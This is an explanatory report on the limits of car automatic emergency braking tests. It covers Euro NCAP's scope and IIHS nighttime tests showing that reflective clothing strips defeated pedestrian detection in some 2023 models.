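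The tests mostly penalise late braking rather than unnecessary braking. If a car slows by more than 35 km/h in a test from 40 km/h or faster, the manufacturer must submit a file showing that false activations are rare in real driving. Euro NCAP may check this with tests in which the car should not brake, but these tests are not part of the regular programme.

Emergency braking is also a narrower task than automated driving. It acts in the last seconds before a collision, while a driver remains responsible for the rest of the driving. The scenarios don't test whether a car slows down early near a crowded pavement, whether it avoids driving into smoke, or what it does after stopping.

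Palao and colleagues acknowledge that a car can earn a moderate to good rating with limited robustness, and that the programme is not fully independent for some of the perception layers because it relies on carmakers' data. They expect robustness to count for more in later versions, with the next major update planned for 2029.

### Reflective clothing

*A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* (Kidd and Spivey, 2025) tested clothing that makes people easier for drivers to see. Kidd and Spivey ran the tests for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group funded by insurers. They drove three 2023 models at 25 mph (40 km/h) towards an adult dummy crossing the track at night. The dummy wore black clothes, black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, a reflective jacket, or white clothes. The crossing was unlit, lit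 to 10 lux, or lit to the 20 lux that the US government recommends.

IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed. These are the results for two of the cars with low beams:

| | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, no lighting | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
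| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5, no lighting | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all for the dummy with reflective strips. The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of all runs and the Mazda in 88%. The Subaru Forester avoided it in every run except one, with the strips at 10 lux, when it slowed by 82%. The Subaru's results make it unlikely that the dummy was impossible to recognise, but the other two cars might still recognise real people in the same clothes more easily.

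IIHS does not know why the strips caused the failures. Kidd suggests that the strips' movement confused the sensors. Brightness alone doesn't explain the Mazda's failures well, because the car slowed more for the reflective jacket than for black clothes when there was little or no lighting. The systems may also have had too few training examples of people wearing such strips at night, but a test of the whole car can't confirm this.

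The IIHS rating test did not include this condition. Its dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers, and the Honda had earned an "advanced" rating for its performance at night. Three cars are too few to estimate how widespread the problem is, but tests by the motoring association AAA in 2025 also found large differences. According to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*, the effects of high-visibility clothing at night ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection. Overall, the tested systems avoided 60% of night-time impacts, up from none in 2019.

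Euro NCAP's research cars were tested with a dummy in a high-visibility jacket, but the 2026 rating has no track test for clothing. Clothing falls under the appearance layer, which carmakers support with their own field data. That layer is worth about 0.11 of the 60 points across all the pedestrian scenarios.
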